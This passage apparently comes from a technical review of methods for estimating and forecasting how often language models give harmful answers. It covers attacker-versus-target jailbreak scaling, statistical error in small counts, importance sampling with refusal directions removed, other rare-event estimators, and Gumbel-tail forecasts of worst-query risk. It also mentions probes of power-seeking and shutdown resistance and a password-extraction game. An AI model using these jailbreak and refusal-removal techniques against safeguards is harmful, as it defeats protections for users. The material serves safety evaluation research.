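In one example, Sonnet did better than Haiku with the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number increased. Haiku was still the better choice because the tester could afford ten times as many queries from it. A stronger query writer therefore doesn't always produce a higher worst-query risk for the same money.

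The overall improvement from 54% to 63% is modest. The 223 settings are not independent trials, and many of them probably share queries. The sample sizes, budgets and price ratios that Jones and colleagues list allow only 123 combinations under their own rules, so the settings must also vary something else, perhaps the question. The experiment used the fixed-sentence probability, which can be tiny for both writers, so a hundredfold difference between them may not matter to an attacker.

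The target's ability matters as well as the query writer's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They first trained the attacking models to stop refusing, so that a refusal to write attacks would not look like a lack of skill. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. Unlike the query writer in the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, the attackers could revise their queries after seeing the target's replies.

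To measure ability, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. Success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. If a is the attacker's score, t the target's score and S the success rate within 25 attempts, all written as fractions, the typical relationship was

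ln(S / (1 - S)) = 1.73 × [ln(a / (1 - a)) - ln(t / (1 - t))] - 0.79.

If both models score 62%, the expression in square brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the target scores 82% instead, the predicted rate falls to about 7% of the goals. If the attacker scores 82% and the target scores 62%, it rises to about 73%.

The formula describes a typical target, but some targets were much harder to attack. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than the formula predicted from their scores, possibly because their developers trained them to refuse very readily or included attacks in the training. More capable models may also have had better safety training in general, so part of the apparent effect of ability could come from that training. Developers seldom describe safety training in enough detail for anyone to measure it.

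The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, below all the leading closed models that Panfilov and colleagues tested as targets, so the study didn't test how well those models would resist an attacker of equal ability. Test scores may also underestimate how well a small model can attack if it has been specially trained to write jailbreaks. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social-science subjects than to their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may explain this, but they found only a correlation.

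In the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, the queries came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more capable model. If a developer kept that query writer while testing a series of better targets, the estimates would probably fall, partly because the writer would be less capable relative to each new target. For a model already in service, the probability can rise as attackers switch to better query writers. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

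## Small counts: sampling error, zeros and faster estimators

If a query produces two harmful answers out of 100, its estimated elicitation probability is 2%, but another 100 answers could easily contain none or four. Many of the estimates in these experiments are based on counts this small. Standard statistical methods can estimate how far such an estimate may be from the true value, and several research groups have developed methods that need fewer answers.

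### The margin of error on a count

If the answers are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the number of successes k among n answers follows a binomial distribution. The estimate k/n then has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of

√(p(1 - p)/n).

Because p is unknown, the tester uses k/n in its place. For 2 successes out of 100, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. When p is small, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so relative precision depends mainly on the number of successes. A standard error of 10% of the estimate requires about 100 successes, which takes about a million answers if the probability is one in 10,000.

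A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, but this works badly for small counts. For 2 successes out of 100, it gives a range from -0.8% to 4.8%. For zero successes, it gives a range of zero width, as if a harmful answer were impossible.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids both problems. Its lower limit is the probability at which k or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer would. For 2 successes out of 100, it runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true probability in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

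For ten successes in 10,000 answers, the interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues misprint the upper limit in a footnote as 0.018%, which is below the lower limit. For one success in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, a more than 200-fold difference. So if a request counts as unsafe because of one harmful answer in 10,000, the probability of a harmful answer is very uncertain, even before accounting for the judge's errors.

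### What zero successes rule out

If a query's probability is p, the chance of no success in n answers is (1 - p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Zero successes in 100 answers are compatible with a probability of up to about 3%. The limit is 0.6% for 500 answers and 0.03% for 10,000. These limits are one-sided, because an estimate of zero can't be too high. A two-sided interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/n for n answers.

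In the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, a query with a true success probability of 2% had a 13% chance of producing no successes in its 100 answers. An attacker who sent the same query another 100 times would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Combining many queries gives a much lower limit, but only for their average. If 10,000 queries with 100 answers each produced no successes, the average probability would be at most about 0.0003%. One of the queries could still have a probability of 2%, because it would raise the average by only 0.0002 percentage points.

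Zeros also make estimation methods harder to compare, because some common measures of error become infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

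### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Each query's estimate is correct on average, but the highest of many estimates is usually too high, because picking the highest favours queries whose success rate in the sample happened to exceed their true probability.

Suppose 10,000 queries each have a 2% true probability of success, and a tester samples 100 answers to each. Each query has a 0.02% chance of nine or more successes, so about two of the 10,000 should reach that number. The highest observed success rate will most likely be 9% and will almost certainly be at least 8%. With 500 answers per query, the most likely maximum falls to 4.8%, still more than twice the true probability.

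The error also grows with the number of queries. In the same example, with 100 answers per query, the most likely maximum is 6% for 100 queries, 8% for 1,000 and 9% for 10,000. Worst-query risk would seem to rise as the tester tries more queries, even though every query is equally effective.

Checking a forecast against a larger set of queries doesn't reveal this error if the tester measures both sets in the same way. A forecast of 9% for the 10,000 queries would look accurate because the highest observed share would probably be 9%, even though the highest true probability would still be 2%. This concerns the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, where Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities from samples. It doesn't affect the probabilities they calculated for fixed sentences, which involve no sampling.

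The example is extreme because all the queries are equally effective. In the Haiku experiment, most queries had very low probabilities and a few had much higher ones. If the best query has a true probability of 60% and the next best 30%, a standard error of about five points can't change the maximum much. The exaggeration was therefore probably smaller in that experiment, at least where the highest shares were large.

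A simple remedy is to sample new answers to the query with the highest estimate and ignore the old ones. In the example, 1,000 new answers would give an estimate of about 2%, and they add little to the million already sampled. The new estimate is correct on average for that query, but it may underestimate the worst-query risk because another query may be more effective.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from a less safe model, in which harmful answers are common. Let P(o) be the probability that the target model gives answer o to a query, and Q(o) the probability that the less safe model does. B(o) is again 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The elicitation probability is a sum over all possible answers:

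p = Σ P(o) × B(o) = Σ Q(o) × [P(o)/Q(o)] × B(o).

To estimate the second form, the tester samples n answers from the less safe model, counts each harmful answer as P(o)/Q(o) instead of 1, and divides the total by n.

Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the less safe model are harmful, and their average ratio is 0.0005. The estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.02%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce an average of one harmful answer per 5,000.

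The estimate is correct on average as long as the less safe model can produce every harmful answer that the target can. But it can vary widely between runs, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.05 at every token, the ratio for a 200-token answer exceeds 17,000. A few answers can then dominate the estimate, so the less safe model should differ from the target as little as possible.

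Angell and colleagues made their less safe models by changing the target's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They found a direction associated with refusal by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, then partly removed that direction. To keep a less safe model close to the target, they could mix its token probabilities with the target's or switch to the target after the first few tokens. After the switch, both models have the same token probabilities, so the ratio stops changing.

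With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 answers. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. These were probabilities of answers that the judge rated as actually harmful. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, with a larger advantage for flattery, which was rarer.

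The tester needs access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) to change the activations. A developer can use this method on its own models, but an outsider with only a chat website or an ordinary programming interface cannot.

### Why the smallest estimates are hard to check

Angell and colleagues estimate a probability of five in a trillion on Phi-4 for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the lowest nonzero share in 10,000 answers is one in 10,000. A count of zero would be compatible with both one in 20,000 and five in a trillion.

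Angell and colleagues also excluded requests with a direct count of zero from the comparison. This removed most of the requests for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, so the comparison mostly tests the method where harmful answers are less rare. It also distorts the comparison at low probabilities. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

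Very low estimates can be wrong because the less safe model may rarely give the kind of harmful answer the target would. Suppose the target reveals something dangerous in a list of steps once in a million answers and in a short story once in 50,000. If the less safe model almost always writes lists, 1,000 samples will probably contain no stories, and the estimate will be about one in a million, which is 21 times too low. Nearly every run would give too low a figure, but the method can still be correct on average because a very rare run would include a story with an enormous ratio.

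Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on events whose probabilities they could calculate independently. They fine-tuned a less safe version of the model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The training needs a signal that increases as the rare event becomes more likely, but it doesn't need examples of the event.

The main event they studied was the appearance of a chosen token in the output. A language model computes that token's probability at every step, even when it picks a different one, so ordinary outputs are enough to calculate the true probability accurately. They tested tokens with probabilities down to about one in a billion on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. For probabilities below one in ten million, 128 answers after training typically put 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

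For tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method used over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. It was less useful for more common events. Estimating the probability of three tokens appearing in a certain order, about one in 10,000, took more than twice as much computation as ordinary sampling. The tests show that importance sampling can work for very rare events, but not that it works for equally rare harmful answers, for which a good training signal may be harder to find.

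### Extrapolating from a mixture of two models

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe model, but they don't reweight its answers. Their method, logit path extrapolation, mixes the token scores (logits) of the original model and a version with its refusal direction removed:

mixed score = α × original score + (1 - α) × less safe score.

At α = 0 the mixture is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. Pernice and Aranguri measure how often several mixtures comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to α = 1. They find that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly with α. For example, if a mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.7 and 1% at α = 0.8, extending the line gives 0.01% for the original model.

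The method was tested on real harmful answers from Qwen 3 4B. For requests that had produced no harmful answers in 100 tries, the test measured how well the method could tell which ones would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

That test measures how well the method ranks requests, which is easier than estimating their probabilities. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score as one whose estimates were correct. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and if it bends before α = 1, the estimate will be wrong however many answers the tester samples.

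The method did better than importance sampling in the same experiment. But that version of importance sampling used the less safe model directly, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to keep the ratios stable. The result doesn't show which method would be better if both were well tuned.

### Copying promising answers before they are finished

Weighted ensemble sampling uses only the original model but devotes more computation to unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted the method from molecular simulation. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses every few tokens to group similar ones. It then copies answers in small groups and removes answers from large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.

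Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them have begun to comply with a harmful request. The method can replace the ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of the copies end as harmful answers, they add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate.

The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model, using one prompt for which the true probability of a toxic story was about one in 80,000. The best grouping, which used the model's activations at first and a toxicity score later, needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many.

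They also tested harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In three categories on Llama, the probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for ordinary sampling to work. For a disinformation request with a probability of 2.6%, the ensemble estimates varied by about 0.5 percentage points between runs, about the same as the expected standard error of ordinary sampling also using 1,024 answers. The ensemble had a clearer advantage for a request about illegal goods with a probability of 0.25%, where its estimates varied by 0.07 points, compared with an expected 0.16 for ordinary sampling.

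Liu and colleagues report smaller errors for their method than for that of Angell and colleagues. But in two of the three categories, the model meant to be less safe gave harmful answers less often than the original model. Importance sampling can't greatly reduce the number of answers needed under those conditions, so the comparison gives little evidence about how well a well-tuned version would perform.

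Weighted ensemble sampling also lets the tester reuse the answers if the definition of harm becomes broader. In importance sampling, a model built to produce one kind of harmful answer may miss the newly included kinds. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, the importance sampling estimate became 58% too low, while the best ensemble estimates stayed within a few percent.

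### Markov chains and multilevel splitting

Another approach starts with a complete answer and repeatedly changes it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut an answer at a random point and had the model write a new ending. They then kept or rejected the new version using a formula that favours answers with more extreme scores. Each answer depends only on the one before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. To estimate how often the original model gives extreme answers, they combined chains that favour extreme scores to different degrees.

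Their model wrote children's stories, and the rare events were stories that were very hard to read or had unusually high or low probabilities under the model. With a similar number of generated tokens, the method reached outcomes many times rarer than ordinary sampling could. Doubling the length of the chains still changed some estimates for the rarest outcomes by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues consider those estimates reliable only to the right order of magnitude.

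The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs a way to continue an unfinished answer and a score that changes gradually, because a judge that gives almost every answer a zero would give it no guidance. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their chosen tokens with a limited budget, it found no successes for events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into several more common steps. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, all above 878 tokens. They made small changes to those prompts, kept the changes whose answers stayed above that length, and again selected the longest tenth. After a third such step, 33.5% of the prompts led to at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability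 is

10% × 10% × 10% × 33.5% = 0.0335%.

This took 3,700 prompts, which would produce only about one success with ordinary sampling. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it works on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues checked it against direct counts in four cases and found good agreement, but they do not claim that it is accurate for much rarer events. Harmful answers would also be harder to divide into steps than long ones, because a refusal reveals little about how close the model came to complying.

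Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations instead of its prompts. They test this on the same kind of rare event as Wu and Hilton, in which a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely output. The method assumes that a fitted distribution describes the activations well. Their method often had smaller errors than an older activation-based method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. The older method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tended to estimate too high.

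Only three of these approaches have results for harmful answers to dangerous requests, all from fairly small open-weight models. None of those tests had direct counts for probabilities below one in 100,000.

| Method | Main requirement or assumption | Models tested | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with changed activations | Model weights; a less safe model that gives similar harmful answers | Five open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers; also flattery and made-up facts |
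| Importance sampling with trained weights | Model weights; a training signal related to the event | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Stand-in: chosen tokens or a profanity score |
| Logit path extrapolation | Token scores from two models; a straight-line trend | Qwen 3 4B | Harmful answers |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | A useful way to group unfinished answers | A small story model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Toxic stories and harmful answers |
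| Markov chain sampling | A gradual score; a way to continue unfinished answers | A small story model | Stand-in: readability or probability of the text |
| Multilevel splitting over prompts | A gradual score; a chosen distribution of prompts | Ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stand-in: very long or repetitive answers |
| Multilevel splitting over activations | Model weights; a fitted distribution of activations | Models with one, two or four layers | Stand-in: one token ranking first |

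## Forecasting the worst query in a larger set

Users may send millions of queries after release, and the most effective of these will probably be more effective than any of the 1,000 that a developer tests beforehand. Jones and colleagues forecast how much more effective it will be. They measure the elicitation probability of each query in a small evaluation set, rank the queries by that probability, and look at how quickly it rises towards the top of the ranking. They then assume that the rise continues in a larger deployment set. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many random values.

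### Fitting and extending the line

The method first converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = -log(-log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. A higher probability always gives a higher score, so the ranking of the queries stays the same. A probability of 0.1% has a score of -1.93, 1% has -1.53 and 50% has 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%, however far the tester extends the line.

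The next step is to estimate how rare each score is. Let S be the survival probability of a score, meaning the share of all queries from the same source that score higher. In an evaluation set of m queries, the i-th highest score has a survival probability of about i/(m + 1). With 1,000 queries, that is about 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues do not state their formula, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer this one from a published graph.

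The tester then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

log S = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the best of n queries, the tester looks for the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so log S = -log n, and

-log n = aQ + b, which gives Q = -(log n + b)/a.

The corresponding probability is exp(-exp(-Q)).

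Suppose the top 1% of queries start at a probability of 0.1% and the top 0.1% start at 1%. A line through these two points has a = -5.68 and b = -15.58. For n = 10,000, log n is 9.21, so Q is -1.12 and the forecast is about 5%. For n = 100,000, it is about 13%. A quicker way to get these forecasts is to use the fact that -log p is a power law in n, so it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n. Here it falls by a third each time, from 6.91 to 4.61, 3.07 and 2.05.

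The formula for Q in the original paper has a sign error, with log n - b instead of log n + b. In this example, the incorrect formula would give 99% for the best of 10,000 queries, so Jones and colleagues are very unlikely to have used it for their forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct formula.

Only the ten highest scores affect the line, so a tester who estimates probabilities by sampling can save computation by stopping early on queries that are clearly not near the top.

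### What extreme value theory supports

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many random values. Its central theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit is one of three types. Distributions with very heavy tails, such as those often used to model large fortunes, lead to the Fréchet type. Many quantities with a fixed upper limit lead to the Weibull type. The Gumbel type covers many of the distributions between these two cases, including the normal distribution.

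A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β exceeds a value x with probability

1 - exp(-exp(-(x - μ)/β)).

When x is large, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 - exp(-ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the probability is then about -(x - μ)/β, which is a straight line with slope -1/β. Jones and colleagues extend this result from maxima to individual queries by treating a large set as many smaller sets. If the highest score in each smaller set follows a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores has the same shape.

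The theorem does not show that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue for this by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's average prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. Trying more queries is also a kind of search for a better result, so the highest score might rise in a similar way. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but the case for using one depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

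Even a distribution of the Gumbel type can have a curved tail over the range that matters. The normal distribution is of this type, but the logarithm of its survival probability curves downwards. The theory implies a nearly straight tail over a given stretch only if the evaluation set reaches far enough into the tail, and nobody knows in advance how far that is. With 100 evaluation queries, the ten highest scores are the top 10%, which may not be extreme.

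### From the tail to three measures of risk

The forecast for worst-query risk is the value that, on average, one query in n exceeds. For large n, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is about 63%. In the example, there is about a 63% chance that the most effective of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability above the forecast of 13%.

To forecast behaviour frequency, the tester chooses a probability threshold and uses the same line to find the n at which the forecast reaches it. The forecast frequency is 1/n. In the example, about one query in 51,000 has a probability above 10%, and about one in 47 million above 50%.

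Aggregate risk is one minus the chance that every query fails:

1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)…(1 - pₙ).

If all the probabilities are small, this is close to 1 - exp(-(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)), so the aggregate risk depends almost entirely on their sum. For 10,000 queries at one in 10,000 each, the sum is 1 and the aggregate risk is 63%. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing a random rank for every query. They assign a measured probability to ranks within the range of the evaluation set and use the line to get probabilities for rarer ones.

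The line may contribute only part of the result. In the example, a deployment of 100,000 queries would include about 900 with probabilities between 0.1% and 1%, which together would produce 2.5 successes on average. The 100 or so more effective queries would produce another 2.5. The aggregate risk would be over 99%, but half of the expected successes would come from queries of a kind that an evaluation set of 1,000 already covers. If the risk is spread evenly over the queries, an ordinary average from the evaluation set is enough without the line.

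### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of their 19 chemical and biological questions. They divided the queries into evaluation and deployment sets, made a forecast from each evaluation set and compared it with the corresponding deployment set. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores and calculated the expected maximum from it. This log-normal baseline relies on typical queries as much as on the most effective ones.

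The table gives average log errors. A log error is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, so a log error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Measure of elicitation probability | Gumbel-tail method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | One fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 (log-normal) |
| Behaviour frequency | Keyword after the words before it | 0.8 | 3.7 (log-normal) |
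| Aggregate risk | One fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 (log-normal) |
| Worst-query risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Keyword in sampled answers | 0.17 | 0.47 (highest value in the evaluation set) |
| Behaviour frequency, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Keyword in sampled answers | 0.76 | None |

For worst-query risk with fixed sentences, the average log error was 1.7, a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts come without a margin of error, so a reader can't tell which ones are likely to be far off.

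Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average log error by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the baseline. In their public summary, Jones and colleagues reported that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. In the closest setting with detailed results, from 1,000 queries to 90,000, the average log error was 1.2, a factor of 16. Each question had 100,000 queries, which allows only one division into sets of these sizes, so this average covers at most 76 forecasts, one for each question on each of four target models.

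The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, and the baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. But a forecaster who predicted exactly the risk level that one in n queries exceeds would underestimate the worst of n queries about 63% of the time. By this standard, the method leans towards overestimation more than they suggest. For a safety test, overestimating is better than underestimating, although it will cause some false alarms.

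The advantage over the baseline was largest for behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when almost no evaluation query had exceeded the threshold, which is when developers most need help. The baseline's error grew from 3.3 with 100 evaluation queries to 4.0 with 1,000, because slightly underestimating the top of the ranking leads to hugely underestimating how many queries pass a high threshold. Averaging the method's forecasts over 1,000 random evaluation sets halved the method's error, but a developer normally has only one set.

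The aggregate-risk forecasts covered deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues reached that number by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so the largest deployments contained at most 100,000 distinct queries.

### Forecasts from sampled answers

The forecasts for Claude 3.5 Haiku are the most relevant to jailbreaks, because their probabilities came from complete answers. The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets had 1,000 to 10,000. The average log error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of 50 for fixed sentences.

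Much of this difference comes from the size of the probabilities. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, a forecast for a query that works 60% of the time can be at most 1.7 times too high, while a forecast for a fixed sentence with a probability of one in a billion can be up to a billion times too high. The forecasts also extrapolated less far. The highest share in a sample tends to be too high in both the evaluation set and the deployment set, which can make a forecast look more accurate than it is.

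The paper gives two values for the average absolute error in this experiment, 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix. The larger value is almost the same as the log error reported next to it, so the main text may give the log error twice. Both values are clearly lower than 0.29, the error from assuming that the deployment set would be no worse than the evaluation set.

In some cases, no evaluation query worked more than half the time but at least one deployment query did. The method gave a forecast above 50% in 75% of these cases. A developer relying on the highest evaluation result would have missed all of them. But Jones and colleagues do not report how often the forecast was above 50% when no deployment query worked more than half the time. Without that false-alarm rate, a developer can't tell how much to worry about a forecast of 60%.

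Jones and colleagues also tested the method on queries that were not attacks. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then answer two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or moving its own data elsewhere. In their summary, they report an average absolute error of 0.05 for the highest probability of the bad option, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. When no evaluation prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would learn something new from a forecast.

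### A held-out test with paraphrases

Angell and colleagues tested a simpler forecast on their importance-sampling estimates for 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to the evaluation set and the rest to the deployment set.

Instead of fitting a line, they used the evaluation results directly. If F is the share of evaluation queries with a probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

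1 - F^n.

Angell and colleagues report that such predictions closely matched the deployment set at several thresholds.

This was an easier test than those in the Gumbel-tail experiments. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so a random split almost always puts some versions of the same request in both sets. The result therefore shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. Keeping all 25 versions of a request in the same set would have tested whether the estimates carry over to new requests.

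The formula also cannot extrapolate. For a threshold above the highest evaluation result, F equals 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however large the deployment. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the Gumbel-tail method but did not try it. This would replace the fixed sentences with a direct measure of harmful answers.

### Ten points and a long extension

A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on chance, and the highest few scores influence it most. In the worked example, if the cutoff for the top 0.1% of queries had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for the best of 100,000 would fall from 13% to 4%, and the forecast for the best of a billion would fall from 67% to 34%. In an evaluation set of 1,000, that cutoff comes from a single query.

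Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the average forecast when the tail is exactly straight and chance is the only source of error. With a line fitted to ten points and a deployment set 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast is too high, matching the score expected from a set 4.6 times as large as the deployment set. One reason is that the highest evaluation score is usually rarer than its assigned survival probability implies. Another is that fitting log S to the scores and then solving for the score gives a higher forecast than fitting the scores directly. The overestimate grows as the line is extended further, which agrees with a tendency Jones and colleagues noticed when they used the method to choose between query writers. Corrections can remove the average error but not the random variation.

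Jones and colleagues never tested a deployment set more than about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set. They expect the method to work for billions of queries because this would need only slightly more extrapolation on a graph with logarithmic axes. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is twice as far on such a graph as their longest test. A bend in the tail that is too slight to notice over a factor of 1,000 could have a large effect over a factor of a million. Nobody can check the forecast without measuring about as many queries as it covers.

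### Kinds of query that the evaluation set lacks

In their summary, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and extrapolating to predict the temperature further down. In many lakes, the temperature drops abruptly at a certain layer, and measurements taken above that layer would not reveal the drop. Similarly, a forecast from a small set of queries misses a rare but effective kind of query if the set contains no examples of it.

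Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. A line fitted to an evaluation set without one would describe only the ordinary queries and might forecast a worst-query risk of 13%, when the true risk in deployment is at least 50%. This error can occur even when both sets come from the same source and users' behaviour doesn't change.

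Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates with real prompts. They used 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and tested eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They made each forecast from 44 prompts and repeated it 200 times with new random sets. At the deployment size with the worst result for each model, the median ratio of the actual highest probability to the forecast ranged from 5 for Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to 246 for the version with 27 billion. Model size had no consistent effect across the eleven models.

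These tests were harsher than the earlier ones because they used only 44 prompts and the factors describe each model's worst deployment size. An offensive first word is also very different from dangerous instructions. Still, every model had some deployment size at which the typical forecast was too low, while forecasts in the experiments with generated queries were mostly too high. The difference may be because a single query writer with fixed instructions produces more uniform queries than thousands of people do. A developer therefore can't treat the method's usual overestimation as a safety margin.

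### When the queries change after release

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their misuse experiments cover only attackers who do not adapt. They suggest that developers draw evaluation sets from past usage or a small trial release. But an attacker who learns from failed attempts will write different queries later. For example, Perez and colleagues rewarded a query writer for success, and it began to write a different kind of query. Nobody could have forecast the rewarded writer's success rate from the original writer's queries alone.

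The forecast can be far off even when the two sets closely resemble each other overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures of difference and still have very different one-in-n scores when n is large. In their construction, only 2/n of the deployment queries come from a more dangerous group. That group determines the worst-query risk but is so small that it barely affects the standard measures.

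A developer can allow for some changes in the queries between evaluation and deployment. Suppose that, for every high risk level, queries above that level are at most ten times as common in deployment as in evaluation. Forecasting for ten times as many queries then compensates for the difference, apart from the method's usual errors. However, the developer must justify the factor of ten, and past data cannot do this for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

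Jones and colleagues also propose using the method to monitor models after release. A developer could keep measuring the elicitation probabilities of incoming queries and refit the line as the highest ones rise. This would shorten each extrapolation and add new kinds of query to the data, though only after someone has started sending them.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

No forecasting method can compensate if common queries carry no information about rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. Their training method repeatedly splits a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. Each time, it makes a Gumbel-tail forecast from the small set, measures the error on the large one, and adjusts the model to reduce that error.

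Training could make a model easier to forecast by making it more dangerous, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. To prevent this, the training blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a query's risk. One trial omitted this safeguard and also kept the same split throughout. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

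The main test with a language model was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the queries were attacks optimized against the model. An evaluation set of 44 queries usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a correction of the forecasts reduced it by a factor of less than 6, whether used separately or together. The new training also lowered the highest probability of revealing the password about as much as ordinary safety training did.

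The risk score in this game was the probability that the password came first in the reply, so the model might have learned to reveal it later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in a harder version of the game by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model revealed it in none.

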